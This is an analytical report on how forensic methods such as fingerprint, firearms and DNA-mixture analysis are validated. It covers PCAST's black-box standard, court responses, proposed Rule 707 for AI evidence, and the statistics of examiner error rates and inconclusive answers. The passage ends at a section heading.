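If four examiners each had a false positive rate of 1 in 300 and erred independently, the chance of all four wrongly matching the same pair of prints would be about 1 in 8 billion. These four did not work independently, because the later ones knew what the earlier ones had decided. They were also all comparing unusually similar prints, since a search through tens of millions of people returns the innocent people whose prints are most similar. The Justice Department's Inspector General later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backward, seeing details in the blurred print that they had first seen in Mayfield's.

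The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, reviewed forensic science as a whole in 2009. According to an article in Judicature, a journal for judges, the review found that researchers had done little rigorous work to validate the basic premises of many forensic disciplines. Firearms analysis and microscopic hair comparison were among the disciplines not yet shown to be valid. The academy also called for blind testing, in which examiners do not know that an item is a test.

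### PCAST's argument

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the presidential council PCAST, examined the validity of forensic methods. When the White House (2016) announced the report, it cited wrongful convictions in which forensic science had played a role.

Forensic examiners say they can tell with reasonable accuracy where a mark came from, using a procedure that involves a good deal of human judgment. Nobody can work out how often they are right by inspecting the procedure, because the decisive part happens in the examiner's head. The only way to validate such a method is to give enough examiners enough problems with known answers, of the kind they meet in real cases, and count how often they are right. PCAST calls this a *black-box* test. In an addendum that answered its critics, PCAST (2017) maintained that only this kind of testing can establish how accurate a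 judgment-based method is, and rejected the idea that it is simply the best of several kinds of evidence.

The addendum takes up three things that forensic organizations had offered instead:

- **Studies of how much patterns vary.** These may show that no two fingers are alike, but an examiner can still confuse two fingers when one of the prints is a smudged fragment.
- **Experience.** PCAST considers it essential for applying a valid method properly, but no amount of it can show that the method is valid. Examiners seldom learn the true answer in a real case, so long practice does not tell them how often they have been wrong.
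- **Certification, accreditation and manuals.** These can show that a laboratory follows its procedure, which is a different matter from whether the procedure gives correct answers.

A study's test problems also limit what it can establish. A study of clear prints does not validate the method for smudged ones, and a study without close look-alikes provides little evidence about accuracy in a case like Mayfield's.

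PCAST set six conditions for a good validation study. The study needs enough examiners and enough realistic items, and nobody in contact with the examiners may know the answers. The researchers should fix the design and analysis in advance, have no stake in the outcome and make their data available. Separate groups should reach similar results in more than one study.

### Two kinds of validity and seven verdicts

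PCAST distinguished the validity of a method from the validity of its use in a particular case. *Foundational validity* means that studies have shown the method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at a level suited to its use. *Validity as applied* means that the examiner can apply the method reliably and did so in the case at hand. It also covers what the examiner tells the jury, which should include the error rates found in well-designed studies. The two correspond to separate requirements of Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which says that expert testimony must use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the facts.

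An excellent examiner cannot make up for an untested method, and a validated method doesn't show that a given examiner is any good at it. PCAST looked mainly at the first problem and reached these verdicts:

| Method | Foundational validity | Evidence PCAST found |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Established | Clear empirical evidence |
| Latent fingerprints | Established | Two suitable studies; false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 18 |
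| DNA from complex mixtures | Established within limits | Tests supported mixtures of three people in which the person of interest supplied at least 20% |
| Firearms | Falls short | One suitable study; false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 46 |
| Footwear, linked to a specific shoe | Not established | No suitable studies |
| Microscopic hair comparison | Not established | No suitable studies |
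| Bitemarks | Not established | No suitable studies, and considerable evidence of unreliability |

The two rates are upper confidence limits, not best estimates.

In 2002, FBI researchers used DNA to recheck pairs of hairs that examiners had called microscopically indistinguishable in real cases, and found that 11% came from different people. PCAST calls this a "stunningly high error rate", but it is the share of positive calls that were wrong, not the false positive rate. The study is still valuable because DNA gave an answer that did not depend on hair examiners' opinions.

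PCAST held software to the same standard. In a New York murder case, two competing programs for interpreting DNA mixtures, STRmix and TrueAllele, had given different results on whether a sample contained a trace (around 1%) of the defendant's DNA. When PCAST met the developers, TrueAllele's Mark Perlin argued that empirical testing was unnecessary because the program's mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. PCAST was not persuaded. Even if the mathematics is sound, the program's assumptions about how DNA profiles behave can be wrong.

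### The replies, and how well they hold up

The Justice Department announced that it would not follow PCAST's recommendations. On the day the report was published, the department said that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet its criteria, a complaint that PCAST traced to the FBI. PCAST invited everyone to name the missing studies, received responses from 26 parties and considered the more than 400 papers they cited, most of which it had already reviewed. None established the validity of the methods that PCAST had judged insufficiently validated. In late December 2016, the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer.

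The National District Attorneys Association, which represents prosecutors, accused PCAST of usurping the courts' role. But NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, quotes PCAST as writing that whether to admit firearms analysis "is a decision that belongs to the courts". In 2018 the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a rebuttal, AAFS (2018), which applied the Daubert tests to PCAST's own report and objected that it was not peer reviewed or generally accepted. The report was indeed not peer reviewed, but any critic could have refuted its claim that no suitable studies existed by producing one.

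Fingerprint specialists worried that an emphasis on black-box studies would use up the money needed to replace human judgment with objective methods. PCAST largely agreed for methods that had already passed such tests, as fingerprint analysis had. For methods that had not, PCAST thought a discipline could stop testifying on the basis of judgment and develop an objective method instead.

The Department of Justice gave its fullest reply in January 2021, after several courts had cited PCAST in limiting firearms testimony. The department first disputes PCAST's claim that pattern comparison belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. It argues that measurement yields a quantity, while examiners compare patterns by eye and report their conclusions in words. This seems right on the definitions it quotes, but it matters little to whether examiners' errors can be measured. Radiologists also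 report conclusions in words, such as "cancer" or "not cancer", and researchers can count how often they are wrong.

The department's second objection is that PCAST had no authority for making all six conditions mandatory, though it accepts that none of them is controversial alone. The objection has some merit, because evidence doesn't become worthless when a study fails one condition. PCAST itself was more flexible in practice, and accepted fingerprint analysis based on studies by the FBI and the Miami-Dade police, which both have a stake in the outcome. In support of its objection, the department cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which accepts several kinds of study as evidence that a medical device works. But the definition the department quotes excludes "isolated case reports" and "random experience", so it gives little support to a method that rests mainly on its practitioners'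 experience.

Its last objection is that black-box studies are not the only way to establish an error rate. It cites an international laboratory standard that lets each laboratory choose how to validate its methods, and British guidance that lists blind confirmation by a second examiner, comparisons between laboratories, and proficiency and competency tests. Some of these use items with known answers, which makes them small black-box tests. The others measure whether examiners agree, but examiners can agree on a wrong answer, as they did in the Mayfield case.

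The department's legal argument is stronger. Rule 702 allows testimony based on experience, and *Kumho Tire* leaves judges free to choose how to assess it, so a court can lawfully admit a method whose error rate nobody knows. But the department's own rules forbid examiners to claim certainty or a zero error rate, or to state a numerical probability unless relevant data support it. Without good studies, an examiner who follows these rules can tell the jury that two marks match but has no figure for how often such conclusions are wrong.

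### What changed in courts and laboratories

Judges have mostly limited firearms testimony rather than banning it. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington, DC, allowed the examiner to say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In *United States v. Adams* (2020), a federal judge in Oregon confined the testimony to class characteristics, the features shared by a whole group of guns. Maryland's highest court held in *Abruquah v. State* (2023) that an examiner should not have told the jury without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. Other judges have admitted identifications subject to the Justice Department's limits on wording. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, some courts keep such testimony from jurors, while others defer to precedent.

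Softer wording is a partial remedy. Saying a gun "could not be excluded" claims less than saying a bullet "came from this gun", but jurors still don't learn how often examiners match evidence to the wrong gun.

The federal rules also tightened in December 2023. Rule 702 now states expressly that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The committee that drafted the change advised forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective.

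Laboratories and researchers have produced far more data than existed in 2009, including further black-box studies of firearms examiners. Since 2015, the Houston crime laboratory has also slipped test items into routine work. Federal support has been less steady. In 2017 the Justice Department let its National Commission on Forensic Science, an advisory body of scientists and lawyers, expire. Alicia Carriquiry, a statistician at Iowa State University, told Undark that federal funders cancelled grants for firearms-error research in 2024.

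### Proposed Rule 707 and evidence from AI

Rule 702 applies when an expert witness relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program without knowing how reliable it is. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold such output to the same standards as expert testimony.

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. Some public commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it.

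Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, set out the new text in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The text would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof. The accompanying note gives the example of "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". The note would also have judges consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether its validation resembled the case at hand. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its answers, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. An expert could overcome that by describing the system's training and citing studies that show a low error rate.

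This is close to PCAST's reasoning about examiners. When nobody can inspect how an answer was reached, a count of right and wrong answers can still show whether to trust it. But the draft doesn't specify what the answers should be scored against. A developer could offer a low error rate measured against expert labels, and a judge would have to notice that the rate didn't count the experts' shared mistakes. The draft also doesn't require a system to beat human examiners, so a court could admit its output without deciding whether it outperforms them.

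Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

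## Studies that test examiners on items of known origin

Several groups have now run large black-box studies of the kind PCAST called for, in which examiners judge items whose origin the researchers know. The main ones cover fingerprints, bullets and cartridge cases (the metal shells a pistol ejects after each shot).

### How the design works

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a study by the FBI Laboratory and Noblis, a nonprofit research company. Later studies followed its design. The researchers made *known-origin items*, whose correct answers follow from how the items were made. They combined 356 latent prints, from 165 fingers of 21 people, with 484 clean prints to form 744 pairs. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in the other 224. The correct answers come from records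 of whose finger left each print, so they don't depend on any examiner's judgment.

Records can contain mistakes too. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes a later study in which a misnamed file put one latent print into two non-matching pairs instead of one matching and one non-matching pair. But anyone with the files can trace and correct such a mistake.

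A study also needs some non-matching pairs that look alike, as the two prints did in the Mayfield case. Ulery's team built theirs from difficult comparisons that came up in searches of an FBI database of 58 million people. For their firearms study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) mostly used pistols with consecutively or sequentially made barrels and slides, because one factory tool can leave similar marks on successive parts.

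Some questioned items should have no match. If every cartridge case in a test matches another one, an examiner can pick the closest candidate and will usually be right. That strategy would be dangerous in a real case, because the gun may never have reached the laboratory. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) write in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* that nearly all earlier studies of cartridge cases had this flaw, which tends to make examiners look better than they are.

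The researchers then assign items to examiners at random, so nobody can choose the easy ones. Each of the 169 examiners in the 2011 study received about 100 of the 744 pairs, and an average of 23 examiners judged each pair. This overlap helps distinguish difficult pairs from weak examiners. Monson and colleagues gave every examiner different sets of bullets and cartridge cases, which makes it harder to tell whether a poor score reflects the examiner or the items. They also varied the share of matching sets from 20% to 46%, so examiners couldn't work out how many matches to expect.

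In the fingerprint study, software showed examiners the latent print first, and they judged whether it was good enough to use. They then saw the clean print and chose between identification, exclusion and inconclusive. They could not return to earlier pairs. Monson's team mailed real bullets and cartridge cases, and kept the staff who dealt with examiners apart from the staff who knew the answers.

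In the rates below, identification is the positive answer and exclusion is the negative one. Unless stated otherwise, inconclusive answers count in the denominator but never as errors. Monson and colleagues reread an item's barcode to confirm each apparent error. They don't describe rechecking the correct answers, so the bias from reviewing only disputed labels applies here too, although it is probably tiny with barcoded items.

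Known-origin items can reveal a mistake that most examiners share. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study with 226 examiners. In 45 cases, an examiner declared a match where the consensus was exclusion, and in 36 of those cases the consensus was wrong. Scoring against the consensus would have counted 36 correct answers as errors.

### Fingerprint examiners

Examiners in the 2011 study made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.15%. If the comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.29%, or about 1 in 345. The false negative rate was 7.5%, and 85% of the examiners made at least one such error. Yet 65% of the examiners said they weren't aware of making any wrong exclusions after their training. This supports PCAST's point that examiners don't learn from experience how often they are wrong.

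Four of the five latent prints that led to false positives came from galvanized metal, compared with 18% of all latent prints in non-matching pairs. The examiners who made the errors rated only two of the six comparisons as difficult. No two examiners wrongly matched the same pair, and on five of the six pairs a large majority of examiners correctly excluded a match.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) then tested whether examiners would repeat their own answers, in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They gave 72 of the original examiners 25 pairs each that the examiners had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the pairs before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most changed answers became inconclusive, but 9 of 265 correct identifications became exclusions.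 Examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated as medium or easier and 69% of those they had rated as difficult.

Examiners repeated none of the four false positives that the researchers retested, but they repeated 68 of 226 false negatives (30%). The researchers estimated that a different examiner would make the same mistake 19% of the time.

These figures help separate random slips from persistent errors. The retested examiners' original false negative rate was 8.8%. If all their errors had been random slips, equally likely on every pair and for every examiner, both figures would have been close to 9%. Instead, some pairs misled many examiners, and some examiners were more prone to the error than others. Training a model on their answers could average out the random slips but not the persistent errors.

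By the time the researchers chose pairs for a new study in 2021, the FBI database had grown from 580 million fingers to 1.28 billion. Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), a set of draft instructions for participants, raises the concern that searches of the larger database return closer look-alikes. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions...* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The study assigned each of 156 examiners 100 pairs, 20 matching and 80 non-matching, from a pool of 300. Examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of non-matching pairs as matches and wrongly excluded 4.2% of matching pairs.

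These percentages include prints that examiners judged too poor to compare, unlike the 2011 rates. Without those prints, the false negative rate is about 5.0%, compared with 7.5% in 2011, and the false positive rate is still about 0.2%. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues report no evidence of an increase in false identifications.

One participant made most of the false identifications. The study had 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs and a false positive rate that rounds to 0.2%, so there were at least 18 errors, and this person made at least 10 of them. The person had about 80 non-matching pairs to judge and wrongly matched more than one in ten. The other 155 examiners together had a false positive rate of about 0.1% or less.

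### Firearms examiners

Monson and colleagues deliberately made their test difficult. They used pistols they expected to leave similar marks, and steel-cased ammunition, which takes marks less readily than brass. The 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons in total, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. Each examiner compared one questioned item at a time with two known items that had been fired from the same gun.

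Guyll and colleagues tested more examiners, 228, but gave each only eight comparisons. They used two pistol models that had circulated among the public, the Beretta 92FS and the HiPoint C9. The table shows the raw counts from both firearms studies.

| Study and items | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 20 of 2,842 (0.70%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.92%) |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 26 of 2,835 (0.92%) | 25 of 1,420 (1.76%) |
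| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 5 of 900 (0.56%) | 1 of 911 (0.11%) |

Monson and colleagues' preferred estimates, which allow for differences between examiners, are false positive rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, and false negative rates of 2.87% and 1.87%, respectively. The false positive rates are several times higher than in the 2011 fingerprint study, but the difference may come from the items, because there is no common scale for the difficulty of fingerprints and bullets.

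#### The dispute over what a match means

In Guyll and colleagues' study, an identification was about 177 times as likely when two cartridge cases came from the same gun as when they came from different guns. This *likelihood ratio* had a 95% confidence interval from 71 to more than 1,000. Multiplying the odds before the examination by this ratio gives the odds that the cases came from the same gun. Guyll and colleagues wrote that jurors who are initially unbiased can start with even odds. In a homicide case in Washington, DC, Guyll testified on this basis that an identification should lead an initially unbiased juror to a 99.4% probability that the defendant's gun had fired the cartridge case.

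Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on Guyll et al. (2023)*, object that even odds are far from neutral. Someone who knows nothing about your birthday shouldn't give a 50% chance that you share George Washington's, although there are only two possibilities, same or different. Likewise, "different source" covers every other gun that could have fired the cartridge case. If *n* guns are equally likely candidates, an identification with a likelihood ratio of 177 gives

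probability of the same gun = 177 / (177 + *n* − 1)

| Possible guns | Probability after an identification |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% |

The critics offer these as illustrations, since other evidence could make the defendant's gun a much more likely candidate than the others. They published the argument the following year in *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence*. Rosenblum and Guyll were paid experts in the same case, Rosenblum for the defense and Guyll for the prosecution.

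The criticism of assuming even odds is right, but the original article partly answered it. Guyll and colleagues calculated how often an identification would be correct for every possible share of matching pairs, and noted that nobody knows the share in casework. The criticism also leaves the error counts unchanged, because the dispute is about how to convert them into a probability for a jury. The same distinction arose in the veterinary study, between a 5.6% false positive rate and a 30% share of alarms that were false.

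Gutierrez (2024), in *More unjustified inferences from limited data in Guyll et al. (2023)*, raises the separate problem that examiners vary and a convenience sample may not represent them. Guyll and colleagues report that no examiner made more than one error, but this is weak evidence of uniform skill because each examiner judged only about four non-matching pairs on average. An examiner who wrongly matched 20% of such pairs would still have a 41% chance of judging four without an error.

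#### Why the bullet study has no headline rate

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that Noblis ran with NIST, the US standards agency. In it, 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons, which included damaged bullets, different kinds of ammunition and several makes of gun. The researchers advise against summarizing the study with overall rates because results varied so much with these factors and between examiners.

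An overall rate depends on the mix of items as well as the examiners' skill. In Guyll and colleagues' study, examiners identified 87% of matching Beretta cartridge cases and 99% of matching HiPoint ones. The overall rate was 93% because the matching cases were split roughly evenly between the two models. If 90% of them had come from Berettas, the same examiners would have scored about 89%.

The Bullet Black Box Working Group, made up mostly of firearms examiners, reviewed the bullet study in *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025). All the false identifications involved bullets of the same caliber with the same number and width of rifling grooves. Almost all the false exclusions involved two questioned bullets of different types, such as a hollow-point and a full metal jacket, fired from the same gun. Two participants made more than half of the false identifications, and three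 made nearly half of the false exclusions.

The group recommends that anyone who cites a rate from the study also state which gun and ammunition were used, what condition the bullets were in, and that rates vary between examiners. It wants a second examiner to verify every comparison decision, including inconclusive ones. Only 12% of participants said their agency always required verification by someone who didn't know the first answer. The group also recommends that laboratories record how often their examiners disagree and look for examiners with unusual decision rates.

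### Which expert does a model have to beat?

Monson and colleagues report that 80% of examiners made no errors on bullets and 79% made none on cartridge cases. These were not all the same people: 64 of the 173 examiners made at least one error on one or the other, so 63% made none. An error-free record is also weak evidence that an examiner is close to perfect, because each did only about 25 bullet comparisons. If every examiner had the average error rates, about 70% would still have made no errors on bullets.

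The false positives are better evidence that examiners differ. If all examiners had been equally likely to make a false match, about 19 people would have made the 20 false matches of bullets, with one person making two or more. Instead, ten people made all 20, and five of them made at least two. The worst performer on the bullets wrongly matched 4 of 18 non-matching sets. Across both kinds of item, 13 examiners made 54 of the 112 errors.

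Monson and colleagues therefore gave each examiner a separate error rate in their statistical model. They assumed that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The chance that an examiner makes *k* errors in *n* comparisons is then

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · B(α + *k*, β + *n* − *k*) / B(α, β)

where C(*n*, *k*) counts the ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and B is the beta function, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The average examiner's error rate is α/(α + β), and for false matches of bullets this came to 0.656%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31% to 1.42%. Treating all examiners as identical would have given a narrower interval, about 0.43% to 1.09%.

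Error rates therefore vary among examiners, and a model's result depends on which part of the distribution the researcher uses for comparison. Suppose that 95 of 100 examiners wrongly match one in 1,000 non-matching pairs, while the other five wrongly match one in ten. The average false positive rate is about 0.6%, and the median is 0.1%. A model with a rate of 0.3% has half the average rate but three times the median, and it does worse than 95 of the 100 examiners.

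The average is the right comparison for a laboratory that assigns cases to examiners at random and wants to know whether replacing them all would reduce errors. But such a laboratory might do better to find the five weak examiners and retrain them or take them off casework, which would lower its error rate to 0.1% without the model. A claim that a model outperforms "the typical expert" requires comparison with the median, which takes a much larger test. By the rule of three, about 500 non-matching pairs without an error would show that the model's error rate is below 0.6%, and about 3,000 would show that it is below 0.1%.

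Beating the best examiner is harder to define. On bullets, 163 of the 173 examiners made no false matches, a score that no model can beat. Some of them were probably lucky. In the 2011 fingerprint study, each examiner made only about 24 of the comparisons that counted toward the false positive rate, and a perfect score on 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. Comparing a model with the best examiner requires choosing the examiner on one set of items and testing both the examiner and the model on another, with far more items per person than these studies used.

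An examiner can also avoid errors by rarely committing to an answer. One examiner in the 2011 study made no false negatives, but correctly identified only 16% of matching pairs and correctly excluded 5% of non-matching ones. In the Noblis bullet study, most of the participants who made no errors also gave fewer correct answers than average. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, found that some of Monson's examiners never answered "inconclusive" on bullets, while others did so more than 90% of the time. A model may make fewer errors than an examiner because it declines to answer more often, so a fair comparison has to include how many correct conclusions each reaches.

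### Volunteers, verification and the mix of items

All these studies relied mainly on volunteers. Of the 256 examiners who expressed interest in Monson's study, 173 took part, and weaker examiners may have been less likely to do so. Monson and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that volunteers perform better. The fingerprint retest slightly supports their reply, because the examiners who took part in it had a higher false negative rate on the first test (8.8%) than those who did not (6.4%).

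Monson and colleagues also report no significant difference in accuracy between examiners who left early and those who stayed (*p* = 0.309). But that *p*-value compares the mix of errors in the two groups (0 false positives and 6 false negatives in one, 10 and 27 in the other), so it can't show whether one group made errors more often.

The examiners also knew they were taking part in a study. They may have been more careful than usual, or less careful because no one's freedom was at stake, and we can't tell which from these results.

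Nobody checked the participants' answers, whereas in casework a second examiner often verifies at least the identifications. Ulery and colleagues estimated in 2012 that if a second examiner independently checked every exclusion, the false negative rate would fall from 8.8% to 1.7%. It would fall to about 0.8% if the two examiners' errors were unrelated, but some pairs of prints mislead both. A model with a false negative rate of 4% would miss fewer matches than one of these examiners working alone, but more than two working independently. Showing that the model improves on a laboratory's current practice requires comparing it with the whole procedure, including any verification.

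The mix of easy and hard items doesn't come from casework either. Monson and colleagues suggest that their error rates may be an upper bound for real cases, because their items were unusually difficult. This is plausible for the similar guns and the steel ammunition. But crime-scene bullets are often damaged, and the test bullets weren't, so casework may be harder in that respect. Nobody knows how common each kind of difficulty is in casework.

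The mix of items matters less if the model and the examiners judge the same ones, because both then face the same difficulties. But a model that is better than the examiners on clean bullets and worse on damaged ones could score higher or lower than them overall, depending on how many of each the researchers include. Separate results for each kind of item would show this difference.

In *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) object that black-box studies of fingerprint examiners don't test any particular method. Examiners follow no single standardized procedure, so the error rates come from a mixture of approaches that nobody has defined. This makes it hard to tell whether a new group of examiners would do equally well. A model is easier to test in this respect because its developer can keep the same version in use after the study. But if the developer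 changes the model, the error rates are for a version that laboratories no longer use.

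## How inconclusive and missing answers change an error rate

Most black-box studies include inconclusive answers in the total but never count them as errors, which lowers the reported error rate. The calculation leaves out answers that are missing because examiners dropped out or skipped items. Inconclusive and missing answers both far outnumber errors, so the way a study handles them can change the error rate more than the errors do.

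### One data set, three error rates

PCAST accepted only one study as a suitable test of firearms examiners. Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues ran it at the Ames Laboratory of the US Department of Energy and reported it in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (2014). It is now known as the first Ames study because the laboratory later helped to run the study that Monson and colleagues reported.

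The team fired one brand of ammunition from 25 new Ruger SR9 pistols. Each of 218 examiners received 15 sets, and each set held three cartridge cases from one pistol and a fourth, questioned case. In five sets the questioned case came from the same pistol as the others, and in ten it came from a different one. No pistol appeared in more than one set in a packet, so an examiner couldn't use one set to solve another. The examiners worked alone, without their laboratories' usual second check, and gave these answers:

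| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same pistol** | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| **Different pistols** | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

("Elimination" is the firearms examiners' word for exclusion. Two comparisons of different pistols are missing because examiners left them blank.) The second row gives three false positive rates:

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | False positive rate |
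|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Dropped | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Failures | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Baldwin and colleagues reported the false positive rate under the first rule. In its verdict on firearms, PCAST excluded inconclusive answers and got a false positive rate of 1 in 66, with an upper limit of 1 in 46. The choice of rule changes the false negative rate by only about one percentage point, from 0.4% under the first two rules to 1.4% under the third.

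Some examiners answered "inconclusive" far more often than others. On the non-matching sets, 96 of the 218 examiners never used it and 45 used it every time. Those 45 gave 450 of the 735 inconclusive answers. These answers count toward the total number of comparisons but can't be false identifications, so excluding them raises the false identification rate from 1.0% to 1.3%.

Everyone judged cartridge cases from the same 25 pistols, so the items can't explain such a split. Laboratory rules probably explain much of it. Some participants told the researchers that they could not eliminate a pistol when all the cartridge cases came from the same model of pistol and brand of ammunition. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022) found that 11% of 79 examiners worked under such a rule. Those examiners reported a median of 40% inconclusive answers in casework,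 compared with 20% for examiners whose laboratories allow such eliminations.

### Whether an inconclusive can be an error

Baldwin and colleagues followed the guidelines of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, which allow an inconclusive when the marks don't support either conclusion. Arkes and Koehler also hold that inconclusives are not errors. Biedermann defends this view in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?* (2026), arguing that an error is a mismatch between what an examiner says and the truth. Two cartridge cases either came from the same gun or did not, and an examiner who says neither has made no statement to compare with the truth. Calling the answer an error requires deciding that the examiner should have given a different one, and knowing whether the cases came from the same gun doesn't settle that.

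This seems right as a matter of definition, but it doesn't justify counting inconclusives as correct. Under that rule, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to everything would have an error rate of zero. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, add that the rule may encourage examiners to opt out of the hardest items. They recommend calculating the error rates twice, once with every inconclusive counted as an identification and once with every inconclusive counted as an elimination, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises for medical tests. For the cartridge cases in Monson and colleagues' study, this gives a false positive rate between 0.92% and 51.4%.

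Dror and Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is an error when the marks are good enough to support a decision. That is hard to determine, and their approach relies on what examiners as a group say, which brings back expert consensus as the reference standard. It would also penalize a model that correctly matched two marks in which most examiners could see too little. Biedermann objects that "inconclusive" describes an examiner's answer, not the item, which can only be more or less difficult.

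Others want to report inconclusives as a separate outcome. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, distinguish *method performance* (how well a method's answers separate matching from non-matching items) from *method conformance* (whether the examiner followed the procedure). The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint* adopts the distinction. The complaint concerned a murder trial in which a Houston examiner testified that there was "no way in the world" a bullet came from a second man's .22 pistol, although later testing showed that it had. The commission wants Texas examiners to show juries two tables for the method their own laboratory uses. One compares the three possible answers with the truth, like the first Ames table above, and the other shows how often different examiners give the same answer.

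An error rate leaves out information that the full table contains. In the first Ames study, an inconclusive was about 33 times as likely when the cartridge cases came from different pistols as when they came from the same one. A juror who hears "inconclusive" may think it favors neither side, and Luby and Kadane cite a warning that prosecutors may even use it as evidence of guilt. In the 2011 fingerprint study, by contrast, Luby and Kadane found that examiners were 2.2 times as likely to give no conclusion when the prints came from the same finger. An inconclusive therefore has no fixed meaning that a general scoring rule could capture.

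CSAFE's *Treatment of Inconclusives in the AFTE Range of Conclusions* (2020) summarizes a comparison of the most cited firearms studies by Hofmann, Vanderplas and Carriquiry. Some studies dropped inconclusives, some counted them as correct and some counted them as incorrect. Overall, examiners were far more likely to answer "inconclusive" when the evidence came from different guns, but not in the European studies. Training and reporting norms vary by region, so they may explain some of the difference between two studies' error rates.

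The three statisticians consider it inappropriate to drop inconclusives. They say that counting them as correct is useful for measuring the examiner's error rate, while counting them as incorrect gives the error rate of the whole process, which also fails when a gun leaves poor marks. A reader needs both rates, which in the first Ames study are 1.0% for the examiner and 34.8% for the process.

### Sensitivity and threshold

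Arkes and Koehler used *signal detection theory*, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they commit to an answer. Suppose each pair of items gives an examiner an impression of similarity that can be scored on a numerical scale. Matching pairs score higher on average than nonmatching pairs, but the two sets of scores overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the score above which the examiner declares a match.

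Two examiners with a *d′* of 3 can have very different error rates. If one sets the threshold halfway between the averages for matching and non-matching pairs, both the false positive rate and the false negative rate are 6.7%. If the other sets it 2.33 standard deviations above the average for non-matching pairs, the false positive rate falls to 1% and the false negative rate rises to 25%.

An examiner who can answer "inconclusive" has two thresholds, one for identification and a lower one for elimination. Either of them gives an estimate of sensitivity:

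*d′* = z(share of matching pairs above the threshold) − z(share of non-matching pairs above it)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. In the first Ames study, 98.6% of matching sets and 1.0% of non-matching sets were above the identification threshold, so *d′* is about 4.5. For the elimination threshold, the shares were 99.6% and 34.8%, so *d′* is about 3.1. The two estimates would agree if all examiners had the same sensitivity and thresholds, and if scores for matching and non-matching sets had the same spread. Their difference is unsurprising because the totals combine examiners who never eliminate with examiners who never abstain.

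Confidence ratings would avoid some of this trouble. If examiners rated every pair from 0 to 100, researchers could try each possible threshold and see the full trade-off between the two kinds of error. They could then compare a cautious examiner with a bold one, or either with a model. Biedermann would have examiners report the strength of the evidence on a continuous scale instead of using the three categories.

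Sinha and Gutierrez reply that signal detection theory leaves out the real-world consequences of inconclusive decisions. Sensitivity measures how well an examiner can distinguish guns, but that ability doesn't help an innocent suspect if the examiner declines to say that the bullet came from another gun.

### Dividing inconclusives between examiners and items

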